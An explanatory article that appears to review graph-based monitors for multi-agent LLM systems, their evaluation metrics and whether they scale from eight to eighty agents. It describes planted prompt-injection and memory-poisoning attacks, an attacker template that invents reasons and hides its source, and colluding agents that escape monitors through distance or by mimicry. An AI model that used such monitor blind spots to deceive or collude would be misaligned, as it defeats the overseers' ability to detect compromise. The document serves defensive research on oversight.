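# When a monitor trained on small AI agent systems can be trusted on much larger ones

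## How a graph-based monitor of AI agents works

An agent system is a group of AI agents, usually language models with access to tools, that exchange messages while they work on a task. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write up the result. When one agent produces something false or malicious, the others use it in their own work, a weakness that a lone chatbot doesn't have. A monitor is a trained model that reads the messages between agents and scores individual agents, or the whole system, for compromise or unsafe behaviour.

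Many of the monitors researchers have proposed since 2025 are graph neural networks (GNNs), which are neural networks that run on a graph. Here, the graph's nodes are the agents and its connections are the channels between them. Developers tend to train these monitors on small systems, often of four or eight agents, and some then offer them for systems of any size. Whether what a monitor learned on eight agents still holds for eighty depends on how it computes its scores.

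### Why one message at a time is not enough

An ordinary safety filter such as Llama Guard checks what goes into a model and what comes out. There is more to check when agents interact. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that agents forward, summarise and amplify one another's messages and store them in shared memory, so one local failure can become a failure of the whole system. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated auction in which an attack on one buyer produces abnormally high bids and the whole auction collapses.

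Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, measured how attacks spread by planting attackers among the agents and counting the share of agents that gave malicious or wrong output in each round. In a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, an attack through the agents' tools raised that share from 3% at the start to 37% after three rounds. In a star-shaped system of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, planted misinformation raised it from 25% to 74%. But on grade-school mathematics problems the share changed little and for some models fell, perhaps because an agent can redo the calculation itself.

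Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a filter inspecting messages in isolation cannot identify which agent is compromised and misses risk that emerges only over several hops. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SentinelAgent* that when coordination itself fails, no single agent need look malicious.

In a pilot experiment for *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a six-agent system with and without an attack on one agent's tools and compared the vectors that represented the agents' states. No single agent's state changed by more than 3.00%, while the combined state changed by 51.78%. Some of that gap may come from the measure, which divides each change by the length of the undisturbed vector. If the six vectors point in different directions, their average is short, so a modest change is large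 relative to it. The experiment still shows how an attack can change each agent's state too little to trigger any sensible alarm but stand out in the combined state.

### Four agents as a graph

Suppose a system has a planner, a searcher, a checker and a writer. The planner sends instructions to the searcher and the checker, both of them report to the writer, and the writer returns a draft to the planner. A message graph represents each agent as a node and each channel as an arrow from sender to receiver, so this system's graph has four nodes and five directed edges. Software stores the arrows as an adjacency matrix, a square table of zeros and ones. For Yu and colleagues, a 1 in row *i*, column *j* means that *i* sends to *j*, but in *INFA-Guard* (2026) it means that *j* sends to *i*. Whoever connects a monitor to a live system has to use the right convention, or the monitor's network will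 pass information backwards.

The next step is to add the agents' texts to the graph. A sentence encoder, a small language model that the developers leave unchanged, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Yu and colleagues give each node the average embedding of what that agent wrote over the last three rounds. Wang and colleagues also attach each message to the edge it travelled along.

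A GNN then revises every node's vector in layers. If $h_i$ is the current vector of agent *i*, and $e_{ji}$ the vector on the edge from *j* to *i*, one layer computes

$$h_i' = \text{update}\big(h_i,\ \text{aggregate}\{\text{message}(h_j, e_{ji}) : j \text{ sends to } i\}\big)$$

The message step transforms each sender's vector together with the edge's data. Aggregation combines the messages arriving at agent *i* into one vector, and the update merges that vector with the agent's own. After the last layer, a scoring function turns each agent's vector $h_i$ into a probability of compromise, $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$. The monitor learns $w$ and $b$ during training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

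In a toy example, each embedding is a single number that measures how strongly an agent's text pushes a false claim. The searcher has read a poisoned web page and has a value of 0.9. Each message is the sender's number unchanged, the aggregation step averages the incoming messages, and the update step adds half the agent's own number to half that average. The scoring step uses $w = 10$ and $b = -4$.

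| Agent | Receives from | Start | After one layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Writer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Searcher | Planner | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Checker | Planner | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Writer | Searcher, checker | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags only the searcher. The writer's score has risen because the searcher sends it messages. After one layer, the planner's score reflects only its own text and the writer's. A second layer raises it to 0.25, because the writer's updated score now partly reflects the searcher's. The number of layers is the network's depth, and each added layer lets an agent's score reflect agents one hop further away. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses two layers, and so covers two hops. Shi and colleagues treat each layer as a stand-in for one round of conversation.

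In the toy example, the second layer leaves the searcher and the writer both at 0.325, so the network can no longer distinguish the source from the recipient. Real networks have ways to separate the two, because they use long vectors and learn their weights from data, but the difficulty remains. A worked case in *PropGuard* (2026) has eight agents, including three attackers that score 1.0 in every round. The honest agents start at 0 and reach between 0.62 and 0.93 by the third and last round, as the attackers influence them. PropGuard breaks ties in favour of the earlier round, because the source goes bad before the agents it influences.

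Besides averaging, the network can aggregate by taking the sum, the maximum, or an attention-weighted average, in which it computes a weight for each sender and scales the weights to add up to one. These rules behave differently as the number of senders grows, though the difference may not show on a fixed set of four agents.

### Verdicts on agents and verdicts on systems

Each score in the table rates one agent. An operator may also want a single score for the whole system, to judge whether the run is safe to continue. This requires a further step, the readout, which combines all the node vectors into one and gives the same result whatever order the agents come in. For the toy example after one layer, a readout by average gives 0.275, by maximum 0.50 and by sum 1.10. Shi and colleagues score both individual agents and the whole system, with a separate threshold for each level, and intervene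 if any score exceeds its threshold.

Some designs don't use pooling. Yu and colleagues judge a whole run by the score of the agent that commits the final answer. When the monitor runs live, they instead use the highest score among that agent and the agents that write to it directly, because the last agent's text may look clean even when the problem began upstream. Under this rule, the searcher's score in the toy example would flag the writer's answer.

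A buyer should ask whether a published accuracy figure measures how well the monitor finds attackers within a system or how well it distinguishes systems that contain attackers from those that don't. A monitor can do the first well and the second poorly, because ranking eight agents against one another doesn't require scores that are comparable across systems.

### How researchers grade a monitor

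Suppose a monitor scores ten agents, two of them compromised. The compromised agents get 0.9 and 0.4. One honest agent gets 0.6 and the other seven get 0.3 or less.

With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags one of the two compromised agents, so its recall, the share of bad cases it catches, is 50%. It also flags one of the eight honest agents, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% with no new false alarms.

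AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a compromised and an honest agent, and the monitor ranks all but one correctly. In that pair, the compromised agent scores 0.4 and the honest one 0.6. The AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A high AUROC means only that a good threshold may exist, and someone still has to find it. Yu and colleagues look for the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep false positives at or below 10%.

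Attack success rate instead measures the condition of the agent system. In most of these studies, it is the proportion of agents whose final output is malicious or wrong. If three of the ten agents give a wrong answer, the rate is 30%, even if the attack didn't cause some of those mistakes.

AUROC and attack success can disagree. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their monitor of that name and G-Safeguard on a chain of agents, some of which had false records planted in their memory. G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.95 and BlindGuard 0.74, but attack success fell by a similar amount under both, from 26.7% with no defence to 7.7% with G-Safeguard and 7.0% with BlindGuard. Attack success also depends on how readily the agents believe one another and what happens after an alarm, so a low figure is weak evidence that the monitor identified the right agents.

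### The families of monitor

G-Safeguard is the standard example of a supervised monitor, one that learns from labelled attackers. Wang and colleagues combined questions from standard test sets with different wirings, which had between a fifth and all of the possible channels, and drew 800 samples. They chose which agents would be attackers, so they could label every agent, and used those labels to train the network to estimate the probability that each agent is an attacker. At the end of each round, the monitor cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags.

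Miao and colleagues argue for unsupervised monitors, which train only on normal traffic, because real attacks are rare, disguised and always changing, which makes labelled attackers hard to find outside a laboratory. BlindGuard creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the embeddings of some normal agents, then learns to place normal agents close together and the corrupted ones far away. It describes each agent by its own text, the average of its neighbours and the average of the whole system, and scores the agent by its average dissimilarity to all the agents. The method therefore relies on attackers being a minority whose text differs from that of normal agents. SAIGuard also trains only on normal traffic, but it learns to reconstruct the agents' states. Before delivering a message, it predicts the states that would follow and treats the message as risky if it reconstructs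 those states poorly.

Temporal-graph monitors also track how agents' interactions change over time. GUARDIAN, by Zhou and colleagues, draws a separate node for each agent at each step, with edges running from one step to the next. A two-layer GNN encodes each step, and a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, combines the steps. Two decoders then reconstruct the agents' texts (as embeddings) and the pattern of connections. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the anomaly score. In one case, four agents disagreed on a mathematics problem, and GUARDIAN removed the highest-scoring one, which was malicious. The remaining three still disagreed, so it removed another that had been hallucinating, and the last two agreed on the correct answer.

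GUARDIAN is unusual because it trains during the conversation it monitors, using earlier steps to judge later ones, so it does not carry fixed weights from small systems to large ones. The number of agents still seems to affect its performance. Zhou and colleagues mainly used four agents, but in one experiment they varied the number from three to seven and described performance as consistent. On mathematics problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, however, the protected system's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the accuracy of a simpler version without the history rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. These results cover only one dataset and one old model, but they give little evidence that the full method scales.

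The fourth family uses a language model as the monitor. SentinelAgent, the system of He and colleagues, builds a graph that includes tools as well as agents, and a language model checks it against written security policies. The model first checks whether the final output violates the user's intent, then tries to trace the fault to one agent or tool, and in harder cases looks for a chain of actions in which no single participant is to blame. It can explain its verdict in words, which a GNN cannot. The evidence for SentinelAgent comes from two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One, and shows more about what it can catch than how often. The design also depends on nobody having compromised the monitor. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) objects that extra language-model agents slow the system down and give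 attackers another target. PropGuard is a hybrid in which a GNN produces the first scores and language models then read the messages around the suspects.

Comparisons between families depend heavily on the kind of problem the test contains. In planted tests, experimenters make chosen agents malicious, whereas organic unsafe behaviour arises during the task. *CatchBench* (2026) observes that graph methods for agents have mostly focused on security, and that none of the evaluations it cites centres on harmless-looking faults such as an agent relying on stale information. Yu and colleagues ran several monitors on both kinds of test, mostly with four agents. The AUROC figures below come from Agent-SafetyBench, where the unsafe behaviour is organic, and from a test with planted memory attacks on common-sense questions.

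| Monitor | Organic | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Qwen3Guard) | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Language model as judge | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| BlindGuard, unsupervised | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained on the same kind of data | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Yu and colleagues' own supervised monitor | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The supervised graph monitors come out ahead, but they had labelled examples from the test's own domain and the filter had none, so the table does not isolate the benefit of the graph. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that labels account for much of this lead. It compared 25 detectors on more than 17,000 actions by agents solving escape-room puzzles, where the errors arose naturally. The graph monitor G-Safeguard reached an AUROC of 0.83. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that uses tables of features such as token counts and embeddings but no graph,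 reached 0.88. Language models without examples reached only 0.54 to 0.60 and cost roughly a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. They were versions of Google's open Gemma model, so the strongest current models may well do better, but having one read every message would still be costly.

### Small in training, any size in use

Generating data from large agent systems is expensive because every agent calls a language model in every round, with a prompt that includes its neighbours' messages. If all agents write to one another, eight agents have 56 directed channels and eighty have 6,320. Wang and colleagues give "prohibitive costs" as their reason for training on eight agents instead of generating data from large systems.

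Labeling the runs adds work, but how much depends on the type of failure. When experimenters plant the attackers, they already know which agents are malicious. When failures arise on their own, someone has to read the record of the run to find where it went wrong, and Ma and colleagues note that this takes a lot of work for long multi-agent traces. They avoided it by building tasks in which every step has a known answer. Yu and colleagues had a safety model label whole runs, which takes little work. When they had GPT-5 audit those labels, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the ranking of the monitors held.

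Training on small systems looks sufficient because a GNN uses the same weights at every node. The layer above doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the toy example had five agents, or five hundred, each would still average the incoming numbers and add half of that average to half of its own number. A network that needed a separate weight for each agent would have no weights for any agents added after training. Wang and colleagues rely on this property when they say G-Safeguard can scale to systems of any size without retraining, a claim they tested with up to eighty agents.

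Shared weights guarantee that the network will return a score for every agent in the larger system, but not that the scores will be accurate. Size generalization means keeping accuracy on graphs larger than any in the training data. It depends on both the trained weights and the graphs they are applied to, so the architecture alone cannot guarantee it. If the toy's aggregation were a sum instead of an average, an honest agent at 0.1 that receives from two other honest agents at 0.1 would get a score of 0.08. With forty such senders, it would wrongly get a score of practically 1, and the network would give no error message.

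## Tests of monitors trained on eight agents and run on up to eighty

Several research groups have tested their defences on larger agent systems than they started with. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on eight-agent systems and ran it, without retraining, on systems of 20 to 80 agents. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on systems of 20 and 50 agents, and Shi and colleagues ran SAIGuard on systems of 20, 50 and 80. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based guard for agents' stored memories on systems of 30 and 50 agents.

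Performance did not collapse at any tested size for any of the three trained monitors. But all four groups measured how far an attack spread after the defence intervened, not how accurately the defence identified the attackers. Something besides the number of agents usually changed too.

### How far attacks spread in the larger systems

Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on the larger systems against prompt injection, in which some agents receive a hidden instruction to argue for a wrong answer. The table gives the attack success rate.

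| Agents | At the start | After three rounds, no monitor | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 9.6% | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 22.8% | 2.2% |

G-Safeguard removed between 77% and 100% of the final attack success, and it did better at 80 agents than at 65. If it had stopped recognising attackers in large systems, the last two columns would be about equal. These results are good evidence against the simplest kind of failure, in which a monitor misses nearly everything once the system grows.

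The 65-agent system stands out, possibly by chance. Wang and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendices how many attackers they planted at each size or how many runs they made, but the percentages give a clue. Every per-round figure they publish for 65 agents is a multiple of 1/260, and all but one of those for 80 agents are multiples of 1/320. Five questions would produce these denominators if a fifth of the agents were attackers and only the honest ones counted (52 × 5 = 260 and 64 × 5 = 320). Four questions with every agent counted would also fit, but then the attackers' own wrong answers should have kept the starting figures well above zero. Either way, each row of results is probably based on only a few questions, so one hard question could explain the result at 65 agents.

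The larger systems also worked differently from the small ones. In the main experiments, the agents all answered the same question and revised their answers after reading one another's. For the scale test, Wang and colleagues dropped this debate setting and had agents communicate with the others they were connected to. They give no result for eight agents under the new scheme, so we can't tell whether performance fell between eight agents and twenty. They also don't report how the agents were connected at each size.

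The questions given to the large systems were probably also easier. Almost none of the agents in those systems were wrong before any discussion, compared with 19% to 34% of agents on common-sense questions in the main experiments.

### What attack success leaves out

A monitor that flagged every agent after the first answers and cut every channel would be useless, yet its attack success rates would have equaled or beaten G-Safeguard's at every size. No agent could have influenced another, so the honest ones would have had no reason to change their answers. Attack success would have stayed at 0% for 20, 35 and 50 agents, about 10% for 65 and 0.3% for 80.

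G-Safeguard must have left some channels open, because attack success still rose somewhat over the rounds in every system but the smallest while the monitor was running. But we can't tell from these results how many honest agents it cut off. Wang and colleagues also plotted how often the agents answered correctly at each size, but this measure can miss the same mistakes, because an agent that can answer the question alone loses little when it stops hearing from the others. In a system where one agent searches and another writes, cutting off the searcher by mistake would stop the work.

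Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on systems with no attackers, using two sets of common-sense questions. Accuracy was 90% on one set and 100% on the other, with or without the monitor, except for a dip to 88.3% with BlindGuard under one wiring. They conclude that the monitor can be deployed without significantly disrupting normal work. But BlindGuard normally flags three agents whatever their scores. If it did so here, every flag was false and accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy on such questions is a poor way to detect false alarms.

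These groups measured detection directly in other tests. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in systems built on CAMEL, a framework that gives each agent a different role. Shi and colleagues report that 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were harmful (its precision) and that it flagged 99.0% of all harmful messages (its recall). Neither group breaks these figures down by the number of agents. An operator with eighty agents therefore knows how far some attacks spread under the monitor, but not what share of attackers it caught or how many honest agents it blocked.

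### Flagging three agents when there are three attackers

After scoring the agents, BlindGuard flags the three with the highest scores and cuts them off. Miao and colleagues tested it on larger systems with a memory attack. After three rounds, it had reduced attack success from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50, both reductions of just over 80%. In their standard systems with random wiring, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 24.7% to 6.7%, a reduction of 73%. Miao and colleagues don't give the size of those standard systems, but Shi and colleagues describe the setup as eight agents with three attackers.

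This is better evidence than G-Safeguard's in one respect, because a monitor that may flag only three agents at a time can't succeed by flagging everyone. Three agents picked at random from fifty would include 0.18 attackers on average, so BlindGuard must have ranked the real attackers near the top.

The same rule is a serious weakness in practice because an operator doesn't know how many agents are compromised. Miao and colleagues explain in an appendix that they flag three agents because exactly three are compromised in all their tests. If a fifty-agent system had the same share of attackers as the eight-agent one, it would contain about 19, and the monitor would flag at most three of them in a round. If the system contained no attackers, the monitor would cut off three honest agents.

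Even a small error in the assumed number of compromised agents can roughly halve a monitor's protection. In one experiment, Miao and colleagues let BlindGuard flag only two agents when three were compromised. On general-knowledge questions with random wiring, attack success was 41.0% with no defence, 26.7% when BlindGuard flagged three agents and 34.0% when it flagged two.

Miao and colleagues used a fixed number rather than an alarm threshold because some of the methods they compared give high scores to nearly every agent. With a threshold, those methods would have cut almost all communication. They also tried BlindGuard with a threshold of 0.5. Against prompt injection, the results were similar for most wirings. Against memory attacks, the threshold raised attack success from 8.7% to 15.0% in randomly wired systems and from 9.3% to 15.7% in star-shaped ones. They ran this check only at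 the standard size, so how the threshold works with 20 or 50 agents is unknown.

Keeping the number of attackers at three also changes how hard the problem is. Three attackers make up 37.5% of a system with eight agents, 15% with twenty and 6% with fifty. BlindGuard's scores depend on each agent's average similarity to all agents, including itself. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between any two honest agents, 0.9 between any two attackers, and 0.2 between an honest agent and an attacker.

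| System | Honest agent's average | Attacker's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, 3 attackers | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 50 agents, 3 attackers | 0.860 | 0.244 | 0.616 |
| 50 agents, 19 attackers | 0.636 | 0.468 | 0.168 |

With three attackers among fifty agents, the gap is more than three times as wide as in the small system, but with 19 it is just as narrow. The fifty-agent test may therefore have been easier than the eight-agent one for a monitor that looks for outliers, and it can't show how well BlindGuard would perform if the number of attackers grew in proportion to the system.

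### Using a fixed threshold in larger systems

SAIGuard doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. Shi and colleagues set its thresholds from the reconstruction errors in runs without attacks. If $S$ is the set of errors, the threshold is

$$\tau = \text{median}(S) + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(S)$$

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve, so the threshold lies about three standard deviations above a typical error. Because a large error for any one agent can trigger the alarm, each added agent is another chance of a false one. After an alarm, SAIGuard blocks the message, replaces a malicious instruction with a harmless one or asks the sender to write the message again.

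Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard on systems of 20, 50 and 80 agents arranged in chains, trees and stars. They report that in every combination, attacks succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with no defense or with XG-Guard, a graph-based monitor that compares agents' messages sentence by sentence and word by word. Of the four scale tests, this one covers the most combinations of size and arrangement. But they published the results only as curves, without the figures, and they don't state how many attackers or runs they used at each size.

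They also don't say whether they retrained SAIGuard or set new thresholds for the larger systems. Its standard setup has eight agents. If they recalculated the thresholds from attack-free runs at 80 agents, the test supports a sensible way to adapt a monitor, but it doesn't show that one calibrated on eight agents can be used on larger systems unchanged.

The chain results are also limited by the short runs. Each run has an opening round followed by three more, in which each agent responds to what its neighbours wrote in the previous round, so a false claim can move at most three links. If a chain of eighty still had only three attackers, they could have reached at most nine other agents. In a star, a claim that reaches the centre can reach everyone in the next round.

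MAPLE-Guard shows what can happen to fixed thresholds in larger systems, but not whether a GNN's weights carry over, because it has no trained weights. Agents in these systems save notes that other agents may read later, and MAPLE-Guard scores the notes instead of the agents. The score is a weighted sum of eight signals, including where a note came from, how it passed between agents, whether it includes a claim that it has been verified and whether it pushes a particular answer. Among other rules, the guard keeps notes that score 0.48 or more out of agents' prompts and notes that score 0.34 or more out of the shared memory. Xiong and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and used them in every test. Their main experiments used eight agents, three of them attackers.

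The larger systems had the same share of attackers as the smaller ones, and their agents were connected at random. Damage was measured as the share of honest agents' outputs that were wrong after the agent had read a poisoned note. With 30 agents, this share after three rounds was 26.5% without the guard and 23.2% with it. With 50 agents, it was 24.3% without the guard and 21.8% with it. The guard therefore prevented only 12% of these errors with 30 agents and 10% with 50.

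The guard did far better with eight agents. Xiong and colleagues tested it on five tasks with two language models in randomly wired systems of that size, and it prevented between 29% and 100% of the damage. They don't name the task used in the scale test, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but the guard prevented a smaller share of the damage in both large systems than in any of those ten cases. They write that it "still reduces" the damage, which is true, although most of the protection seems to be lost. They also point out that more agents bring more attackers and more interactions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size. An operator who adds agents will usually add interactions too, so the combined effect is worth knowing even if its cause is unclear.

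### What changed besides the number of agents

There is a reasonable case for trusting trained monitors on larger systems. Tests of three separately designed systems found no size at which the monitor stopped working, and Shi and colleagues tested three wirings with up to eighty agents. In the toy example, a network that adds up its inputs gives every well-connected honest agent a score near 1. If anything like that happened in these tests, it wasn't bad enough to let attacks through. The added computation doesn't look like an obstacle either. BlindGuard has to compare every pair of agents, 28 pairs for eight agents and 3,160 for eighty, but these comparisons take little computation next to calls to a language model. At the standard size, Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard lengthened a three-round run from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

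The weakness of this case is that no test changed the number of agents and nothing else.

| Monitor | Training size | Test sizes | What the test measured | What else changed or is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 8 agents | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | Share of agents with malicious or wrong output; answer accuracy | Interaction scheme changed; attackers, runs and wiring not stated |
| BlindGuard | 8 agents, according to Shi and colleagues | 20, 50 | Share of agents with malicious or wrong output | Attacker share fell to 15% and 6%; runs and wiring not stated |
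| SAIGuard | 8 agents by default | 20, 50, 80 | Attack success, shown as curves | Attackers, runs and any retraining not stated |
| MAPLE-Guard | None; fixed rules, mainly tested on 8 agents | 30, 50 | Share of honest agents' outputs that were wrong after reading a poisoned note | More attackers and interactions; task and runs not stated |

The attack success figures aren't comparable across rows. Wang and colleagues count misled agents, so each one in a group of fifty adds 2 percentage points. Shi and colleagues count the test cases in which an attack succeeds, and for some attacks a single honest agent using the wrong tool can be enough. The interventions also differ. G-Safeguard leaves an attacker in place and stops other agents from receiving its messages, while SAIGuard can replace the malicious instruction before the agent acts on it. A lower figure for SAIGuard may therefore be due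 as much to a stronger response to an alarm as to better detection.

All four groups also planted the attacks themselves, which may make large systems look easier to monitor than they are. In G-Safeguard's experiments on common-sense and general-knowledge questions, every attacker follows the same template, which tells it to treat a supplied answer as correct, invent reasons for it and not reveal its source. A monitor may be able to detect text written from such a template whether the system has eight agents or eighty.

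An experiment by Miao and colleagues suggests how much a monitor can detect from text alone. They removed BlindGuard's trained network and scored agents by comparing the embeddings of their texts, without using information about which agents were connected. Across four wirings at the standard size, this simple method had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 against memory attacks, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the full monitor. The network helped more against prompt injection, where the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 without it and 0.75 to 0.86 with it, although the full monitor did slightly worse than the simple method in randomly wired systems.

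If most of the signal is in the text, a monitor can do well at eighty agents even when its message passing adds nothing useful on a graph of that size. A harder test would use an attack in which each message looks ordinary and only the pattern of communication reveals the attack. None of the four groups tried such an attack on a large system.

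## Working out how far the monitor must see

A two-layer monitor scores each agent using that agent's text and the texts of agents up to two hops away. When more agents are added, the information the monitor needs can end up farther away than that, so the first thing to check is whether a monitor limited to a fixed number of hops can do the task at all.

In a chain where each agent exchanges messages with the agents on either side, the two ends are seven hops apart if there are eight agents and 79 hops apart if there are eighty. A two-layer monitor sees two hops in both chains, so its score for an agent in the middle draws on five agents, which is 63% of the small chain but 6% of the large one. Suppose the monitor can judge an agent correctly only if it can see where a false claim started. If the claim starts at a random agent, the source is within two hops of a randomly chosen agent 53%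 of the time in the chain of eight and 6% of the time in the chain of eighty.

Other wirings stretch less. The table gives the diameter of each, which is the largest number of hops between any two agents.

| Wiring | 8 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 79 |
| Binary tree, filled level by level | 5 | 11 |
| Star | 2 | 2 |
| Every agent writes to every other | 1 | 1 |

Dense random wiring behaves more like the star. If eighty agents were randomly wired with a fifth of all possible channels, the lowest density in G-Safeguard's training graphs, about 97% of pairs would be within two hops of each other. Such a system would therefore be a poor test of whether the monitor can see far enough.

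### Dependency radius

Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, give an exact definition of how far a network must see. Let $f(G,v)$ be the right answer for agent $v$ in a message graph $G$ with $N$ agents, for example 1 if the agent is compromised and 0 if not. Let $B_k(G,v)$ be everything within $k$ hops of $v$, including the agents, their texts and the channels between them. The lowest mean squared error that any rule $g$ can reach from that view is

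$$\mathcal{E}_N(k) = \min_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(G,v) - g(B_k(G,v))\big)^2\big]$$

The rule can be anything, not just a neural network. The average runs over systems of size $N$ of the kind the operator will use, and over the agents in them. The dependency radius is the smallest number of hops that brings this error within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$L_\epsilon(N) = \min\{k : \mathcal{E}_N(k) \le \epsilon^2\}$$

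Wang, Luo and Wang distinguish three regimes by how $L_\epsilon(N)$ changes as the graph grows. In the bounded regime, it stays below some fixed number. In the middle regime, it keeps growing, but more slowly than the diameter. In the third, it grows in proportion to the diameter. Their examples use nodes that each hold an independent random number. Counting a node's neighbours is a bounded task. On a ring of $N$ nodes, summing the numbers within $\sqrt{N}$ hops falls in the middle regime, and summing all of them falls in the third.

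The regime also depends on the tolerance and on how often each answer occurs. The average of all the numbers on the ring depends on every node, but it approaches zero as the ring grows, so a predictor that reads nothing and always answers zero will meet any fixed tolerance on a large enough ring. Rare attackers have the same effect. If exactly one agent in eighty started a cascade, a monitor that gave every agent a score of 1/80 without reading any messages would have a mean squared error of about 0.012, well within a tolerance of 0.12. To get a useful radius, an operator should calculate it on a set with as many bad cases as good ones.

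### Sorting oversight questions by radius

Wang, Luo and Wang tested their ideas on synthetic graphs and chip design, not on AI agents, but their definition applies to any question about a node. The table sorts five questions that an operator might use a monitor to answer.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Is this agent's own text malicious? | The agent's text | Bounded (radius 0) |
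| Is this agent repeating a neighbour's falsehood? | Its text and its neighbours' texts | Bounded (radius 1) |
| Which agent started a cascade? | The route back to the source | Up to the diameter, unless the monitor knows when each message was sent |
| Are two agents that never talk directly colluding? | The behaviour of both | Up to the diameter |
| Is most of the system compromised? | Every agent | Up to the diameter, unless a readout combines all the agents |

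Answering the first question can require looking a hop or two further for context. For example, an instruction to delete a backup is routine if the planner asked for it but malicious if it comes from a hijacked agent. But most of the planted attacks in the published tests can be caught at a radius of zero or one, which may be why monitors trained on systems of eight agents still performed well on systems of eighty.

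For cascades, how far the monitor must see depends largely on what it records. If it has the time of every message, it can check whether an agent made the false claim before any of the agents that write to it, which requires seeing only one hop away. If it only knows which agents hold the claim now, it has to look at the whole affected region, and even that may not be enough. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, studied how well an observer can find the source of a rumour from a record of who has heard it but not when. On a chain, the chance of naming the right source goes to zero as the rumour spreads, because the affected stretch looks much the same whichever agent near its middle started it. On trees in which every node has the same number of neighbours, three or more, the chance stays above zero but below one half. *Rumors in a Network* (2009) shows that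 the chance on a chain shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is how long the rumour has been spreading.

Agents' messages contain more evidence than this model includes, because their wording can show who copied whom. But a monitor can also lose information about timing. Yu and colleagues' monitor averages each agent's text over three rounds, which blurs the order in which agents picked up a claim.

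A monitor that sees the full record of a run can still misidentify the cause of a failure. *AgentTrace* (2026) gave a language model the full record of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. In 82 of its 173 mistakes, the model named the step where the failure surfaced instead of the earlier step that caused it.

Short test runs can hide how far a monitor must see. The SAIGuard runs were so short that tracing a false claim never took more than three hops. In a deployed system that runs for fifty rounds, it could take more.

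Collusion is harder because it involves more than one agent. *Colosseum* (2026) describes it as a coalition of agents that pursues secondary goals at the expense of the shared one. One conspirator's score can reflect the other's behaviour only if the two are no further apart than the monitor's depth. A third agent's score can reflect both, but only if they are within twice that depth of each other. In the chain of eighty, no score from a two-layer monitor can therefore reflect both members of a pair more than four hops apart. A secret channel between them doesn't shorten the distance, because the message graph leaves it out.

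Each agent's text may not reveal collusion. In one environment in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. *Colosseum* found the opposite problem, in which agents planned in writing to collude but often didn't act on the plan. A monitor that compares every pair of agents directly, as BlindGuard does, avoids the distance limit. But BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, and colluders may deliberately behave like the other agents.

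The view needed to answer the last question, whether most of the system is compromised, depends on how the compromised agents are spread. If they are scattered at random, any neighbourhood is a fair sample. Five agents give an estimate of the compromised share with a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, and a somewhat wider view improves the estimate at any system size. But compromise spreads along channels, so it tends to cluster. If one half of an eighty-agent chain is compromised and the other half is clean, a two-hop view would give an estimate of 100% at one end and 0% at the other.

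A readout avoids this without extra layers. If the monitor can judge each agent from nearby information, the share is the average of those judgements. BlindGuard's system-wide average also carries some information from beyond each agent's neighbourhood. Wang, Luo and Wang's definition excludes such global summaries, so an operator should check whether a monitor has one before applying their limits to it.

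### The limit on a fixed number of layers

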